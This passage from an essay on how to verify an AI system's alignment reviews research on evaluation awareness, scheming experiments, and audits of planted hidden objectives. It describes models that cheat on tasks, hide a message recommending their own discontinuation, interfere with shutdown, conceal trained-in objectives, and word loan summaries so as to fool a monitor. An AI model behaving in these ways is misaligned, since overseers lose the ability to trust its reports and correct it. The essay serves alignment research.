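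| Representational | The state that represents its goal represents the cheese and drives its moves | Finding the state, then changing it and watching the agent | Whether there is a second goal state that nobody has found |
| Functionalist | Whatever state plays the role of a desire in it is a desire for the cheese | Behavioural tests combined with interventions on the candidate state | Whether the state plays the same role in situations nobody has tried |

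Anyone verifying a language model's alignment would also have to say whether the result applies to the model, one of its characters or a single conversation.

### What clean tests can prove

On the dispositional account, the certificate covers the whole behavioural profile, but tests only sample it. Let $p$ be the share of inputs on which the system misbehaves. If testers pick $n$ inputs independently, the chance that they see no misbehaviour is $(1-p)^n$. With 95 percent confidence, they can rule out any $p$ that makes this chance less than 5 percent, which leaves

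$$p \leq 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 3,000 clean tests, the testers can therefore be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is at most about 0.1 percent. If the true rate were higher, at least 95 percent of such sets of 3,000 tests would include a failure. A rate just below 0.1 percent would still mean almost a thousand failures in a million uses. To rule out a rate above one in a million with the same confidence, the testers would need about three million clean tests.

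The tests also have to be independent. If the testers write 30 scenarios and reword each one 100 times, but the system treats all versions of a scenario alike, they have in effect run only 30 tests, and the failure rate could be as high as 9.5 percent.

The most serious limit is that the bound applies only to inputs from the same source as the tests, so 3,000 clean runs with the cheese in its usual corner don't bound failures in other mazes. Tests of a single agent also show little about what it does around others. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine two mice looking for the same cheese. If one sees the other walk away from the smell, its best move depends on whether the other is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and no number of solo runs would show how it handles this.

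Developers can try to make their tests resemble real use, but a language model may still notice the difference. Anthropic's system cards suggest that models increasingly recognise tests and act on this. However, the latest card gives little idea of how their behaviour changes, as cheema argues in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026).

A model may behave better when it knows that someone is testing it. peralice (2026), *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, provides some evidence for this from a quick and tentative experiment with a task that tempts models to cheat. When an extra line at the start of the prompt told the model that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34 to 7 percent, while the earlier Fable 5.1's hardly changed, from 57 to 53 percent.

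But Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found a difference in the other direction. They studied how OpenAI's agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six models did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable situations in real use. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for changed its performance substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the description was correct. A failure rate from tests may therefore be too high or too low, and more tests of the same kind won't correct it.

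### What a failure reveals

When a system misbehaves in a test, the inspector still has to work out what it was disposed to do. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. The ape researchers were impressed by anecdotes, such as one about a chimpanzee who signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. Then the psychologist Herbert Terrace systematically recorded the signs of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it.

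Summerfield and colleagues see similar faults in the evidence for scheming. One study of models playing chess against a strong program counted unexpected moves as attempts to cheat, though they might have been bad moves. Other researchers told a model to achieve a goal at all costs, let it discover that its developers wanted something else, and reported that it sometimes worked against the developers. Summerfield and colleagues point out that a model might waver in the same way if someone told it to recommend one dessert and then mentioned that another was better. They don't dismiss the possibility of scheming, but they don't think high stakes justify a lower standard of evidence. The models in these studies are now old, but the criticism is about how researchers designed the experiments.

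A dispositionalist can't ignore a contrived scenario, because what the model does there is part of its dispositional profile. But a model that avoids shutdown in such a scenario could be disposed to resist shutdown or to follow whichever instruction is most emphatic, and these dispositions lead to different behaviour elsewhere. To tell them apart, researchers need control conditions that change one thing at a time.

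Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) ran such comparisons on a large scale in *Propensity Inference*. They built 11 simulated workplaces in which a model could do something its users would disapprove of, such as hiding a message that recommended discontinuing the model. They varied 12 features of each situation independently. Six were strategic features, such as whether the model's goals conflicted with people's or whether anyone would review its actions, which should matter to an agent pursuing its own ends. The other six, such as the date and the amount of irrelevant text, should matter less to such an agent or matter for other reasons. They collected 628,653 samples from 23 models.

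They measured the effect of each feature on the *odds* of misbehaviour, the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A feature that doubles the odds raises a rate of 1 percent to about 2 percent, and a rate of 33 percent to 50 percent. Their model adds up the effects of all the features:

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = b + c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_{12}$$

Here $P$ is the probability of misbehaviour, $b$ is a baseline for each model and workplace, and each $c$ is the effect of one feature's current setting.

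Järviniemi and colleagues prefer these comparisons to simple failure rates because the same rate can have different causes. If a newly trained model interferes with its own shutdown less often, it may care less about surviving, or it may be more reluctant to interfere with anything people have set up. The two explanations lead to different predictions about threats that don't look like a shutdown. Researchers could compare how often the model interferes when doing so would save it with how often it interferes when doing so would make no difference to its survival.

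The strategic features accounted for slightly over half of what the statistical model could explain. Giving a model a goal, or putting its goal in conflict with people's, increased misbehaviour in 92 percent of the cases where either had a clear effect. But it made little difference whether the misbehaviour would achieve anything. This is some evidence that the models responded more to the story in the prompt than to the consequences of their actions, although they may have missed the information about consequences, which was often subtle.

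The study also shows how hard it is to infer a goal from a pattern of behaviour. In one workplace, a user asked the model to send an urgent email opposing a purchase. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models almost always sent it when there was no conflict of goals. When there was one, they often asked the user for clarification first, which may be sensible. Järviniemi and colleagues call their method "behaviourist in nature" and say they had no explicit model of what outcomes the language models were acting towards. They had also adjusted the workplaces until some misbehaviour appeared, because their first versions typically produced none. To avoid favouring the explanations they were testing, they checked each adjustment on random combinations of features and models. They don't know how well the results carry over to ordinary use.

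### Audits for a planted objective

On the representational account, the inspector has to find the state that represents the system's goal and show that it drives action. Researchers have practised on models whose objective they planted themselves. Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to seek high scores from the program that graded its answers, and to conceal this. Four teams who didn't know the objective then investigated the model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found it. The techniques available included sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features, and prompting the model to write the user's side of the conversation, where it might reveal what it concealed as an assistant.

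Sheshadri and colleagues extended this to 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or cheating on impossible programming tasks. Some learned the behaviour from example conversations and others from invented documents that described it. The researchers then trained all of them not to confess. An AI agent investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses and succeeded if at least one was right.

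With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5 percent of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0 percent without looking inside the model. It used a second AI to write many openings, which the model continued as plain text outside the chat format. Tools that read or changed the model's activations raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. These tools made little difference on models that had learned from conversations, and were slightly worse than chat alone on models with the stronger training. On the hardest group of models, the success rate averaged 22.2 percent across all tools.

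An investigator can also fail to understand the right evidence when a tool provides it. When an agent investigated a model that cheated on programming tasks, a sparse autoencoder revealed features related to the format of programming competitions, but the agent went on to ask general questions about puzzles and coding.

In these audits, an investigator succeeds by describing the hidden behaviour, whatever caused it. This is less than the representational account requires, because investigators did not have to find a state that represented the objective or show that editing that state would redirect the model. Many of the behaviours, such as becoming more and more cheerful, are also hardly objectives.

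### Do planted objectives resemble natural ones?

An audit that succeeds on a planted objective may fail on one that arose in ordinary training. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted three harmless quirks in small language models: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that the models showed each quirk about equally often. Even so, tools could read a quirk from a model's activations much more easily after some methods than after others. The quirk was often harder to read when the researchers mixed it into the data for a normal stage of training, which is closer to how a real quirk would arise, and usually much harder when they trained a second model to imitate one with the quirk.

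More realistic training can make auditing easier. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found that planting a behaviour often damages the rest of the model, and that this damage can make the behaviour harder to find. They examined models that other researchers had trained to use a hidden rule to decide whether to buy a car. These models scored 85.7 percent as well as the original model on general conversation. Wang and colleagues retrained them more gently, and the more a model's general abilities recovered, the more a common tool that translates intermediate activations into words tended to help an investigator work out the rule. Since realism can make an audit easier or harder, an inspector can't simply subtract a safety margin from the success rate on planted objectives.

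Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, studied odd responses that language models gave to ordinary prompts, rather than planted behaviour, and edited the prompts to find the causes. For example, Google's Gemma-3-27B misdescribed a short function in 26 of 30 attempts, apparently because the function's inputs were named "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the mistake only once in 30 attempts.

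Three tools that read activations didn't improve an AI's predictions of whether a given edit would change another model's behaviour, although all three had helped in audits of planted behaviour. A planted quirk often shows up as an out-of-place concept, such as a secret word that appears nowhere in the prompt. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually something in the prompt, and the tools registered both the cause and the behaviour without connecting them. One tool explicitly stated a causal link for only 0.6 percent of the edits that did change the behaviour.

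The inspector could not solve this problem by asking the model about itself either. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict their own responses to such edits. The models improved, but a different model trained on the same data predicted those responses just as well. The tests did not allow the tools to change activations, so these results leave open whether interventions would do better.

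### When the search finds nothing

How much an unsuccessful audit should reassure the inspector depends on how often the audit finds objectives that are there. Suppose the inspector thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a model has a hidden objective, and uses a method that succeeds 22 percent of the time and never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing, the chance is still

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.78}{0.1 \times 0.78 + 0.9} \approx 8\%$$

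With a method that succeeds 58 percent of the time, the chance falls to about 4.5 percent. *AuditBench* reports these success rates for its hardest group of models and for its best tool across all models, and it is doubtful that either applies to objectives nobody planted.

If no state in the model represents its goal, a tool that looks for such states will never find one, and the chance stays at 10 percent. On a strict representational account, the inspector could then truthfully certify that the model had no misaligned goal, even if it behaved just like a system that had one. That certificate would be of little use to anyone affected by the system, so the inspector would need behavioural evidence as well, whichever account of "goal" is right.

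### Deception without labels

A functionalist account requires both behavioural tests and interventions on the state that plays the goal's role. But before researchers can trust an automatic method for recognising such a state, they have to test it on cases where they know the answer. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers don't have such cases for deception.

Smith and colleagues are concerned with strategic deception, in which a system tries to give someone a false belief to bring about some outcome. To label an example as strategic, researchers have to know what the system believes and wants. Smith and colleagues describe beliefs, desires and actions as a triad in which knowing any two helps us work out the third, but with a language model, researchers usually know only the actions.

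An action can look the same whether it is strategic or not. A dog whines at the door, then plays outside instead of relieving itself. It may want its owner to believe that it needs to go out, or it may just have learned that whining opens the door. Smith and colleagues suggest watching what it does when the owner is clearly sceptical. If it keeps whining, it has probably learned a habit. They raise the same question about a model that was rewarded for favouring some nationalities when summarising loan applications, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically. It may have planned to fool the monitor, or it may have learned a reflex.

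Role-play makes it harder to label a model's statements as honest or dishonest. The MASK dataset tests models' honesty with scenarios such as a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the President. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that everything was secure, but it also described its own posture and steady voice, as if it were writing fiction. MASK would count the assurance as dishonest. After such prompts, Gemini nearly always gave its real identity when told to stop role-playing. After a prompt that simply stated it was Qwen, another company's model, it was very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. Smith and colleagues think this prompt may have changed what Gemini believed, in which case it was not lying.

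The obvious ways to avoid the problem have limitations. Researchers could label a response as deceptive when the model's written reasoning describes it that way, but they would miss any deception the model doesn't write down. They could plant a false belief in the model and train it to lie about that belief, but they would first have to show that the model had acquired it.

Deception is hard to label mostly because evidence is missing, not because beliefs are indeterminate. A belief only has to be precise enough to conflict with what the person says. For example, there may be no fact about exactly where someone believes they left their keycard, but if they think it is at home and say it is on the train, they are lying.

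Interventions could help with some of the labels. An experimenter could tell the loan model that nobody was monitoring its summaries. A model that had been hiding its reasons might begin to mention nationality, while one with a reflex would probably not change. If the summaries did change, the experimenter could look for the internal state that represents the monitor, alter it without changing the prompt, and see whether the summaries changed in the same way. This would be good evidence that the model's wording depended on the monitor. Testing a detector would take many such cases, each with its own experiments.

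### Should behaviour come first?

Friedman and Duede think researchers are wrong to start by looking for beliefs and desires inside language models. They compare this to studying an ostrich feather in isolation, which would not teach anyone that birds fly. Biologists have to see birds fly before they can ask what feathers contribute. Friedman and Duede propose observing what a language model does while varying the four main parts of its environment: its training and standing instructions, the user's prompts, the tools it can use, and how much of the conversation it retains.

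One of their examples is an experiment in which models said whether governments should ban single-use plastics and then chose between disposable and reusable cutlery. Both their stated opinions and their choices shifted after they debated the question or read about it. Developers don't have to decide whether models have beliefs to learn from this that tests in short conversations are a poor guide to how models behave in long ones.

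Friedman and Duede ask for *severe* tests, which a system would almost certainly fail if the hypothesis were false. The 3,000 clean tests are severe for the hypothesis that the failure rate on similar inputs is below 0.1 percent, at least when the alternative is a rate well above that. Friedman and Duede admit that good behaviour in one context doesn't guarantee it in another, and they regard this caution as a strength of their approach.

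The best reply is that a severe behavioural test may be impossible for the hypothesis inspectors worry about most, that the model is scheming. Smith and colleagues cite the common argument that a sufficiently capable schemer would be extremely hard to tell apart from an honest model by its behaviour. A system that hid its goal as well as the secretive maze agent does would pass every behavioural test of its honesty, so the inspector would have to intervene on its internal states.

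This reply shows that behavioural evidence isn't always enough, but it doesn't show that internal methods can replace it yet. Smith and colleagues themselves say that nobody can yet test a deception detector properly, and the tools that Karvonen and colleagues tried did not help with natural behaviour. Researchers should edit the prompt and see what happens where they can, as Karvonen and colleagues did for one or two dollars per investigation. They think interpretability tools matter most where no such check exists, for example in finding out whether a model acted as it did because it recognised a test without saying so. Friedman and Duede don't reject research on models' internals, so the practical disagreement is mostly about how much weight to give it.

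### If there is no true goal

If a system's goal is indeterminate, as it may be for the maze agent that runs to the cheese in some mazes and to the corner in others, there is no fact about what its true goal is. The inspector can still ask whether the agent would ever run past the cheese, and that question has an answer because the weights determine how likely each move is in any given maze. If the goal is only partly indeterminate, the inspector can also certify any claim that is true on every acceptable interpretation of it.

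Language models usually choose their words partly at random and give almost any sentence some tiny probability, so the literal answer to "would it ever say this?" is nearly always yes. An inspector has to ask how often the system would say it, and on which inputs. The forbidden behaviour also has to be something that people can recognise without knowing the system's goal. For example, they can check whether the system reports that a program passed its tests when the program failed, but asking whether it deceives users brings back all the difficulties of labelling.

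With those precautions, indeterminacy makes one part of verification easier, because the inspector doesn't have to choose between goals that lead to the same behaviour or keep looking for a state that may not exist. Instead of certifying that the system has a particular goal, developers could list things it does less than a stated fraction of the time.

Without a definite goal to predict from, the inspector may have to test every kind of situation separately, which makes the evidence harder to gather. Järviniemi and colleagues varied 12 features. Even if each had only two settings, there would be 4,096 combinations, and 3,000 clean tests of each would take more than 12 million runs. They needed far fewer because they assumed that each feature changes the odds by a fixed factor, whatever the other features are. That assumption is less plausible for a system whose behaviour fits no short description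 than for one with stable aims.

Indeterminacy makes it easier to say what a certificate should cover but harder to justify a broad one. The most practical response may be to limit where the system operates. If the maze agent is reliable when the cheese is in the top-right corner, its owners can restrict it to such mazes, where the tests apply, without having to decide what its goal is.
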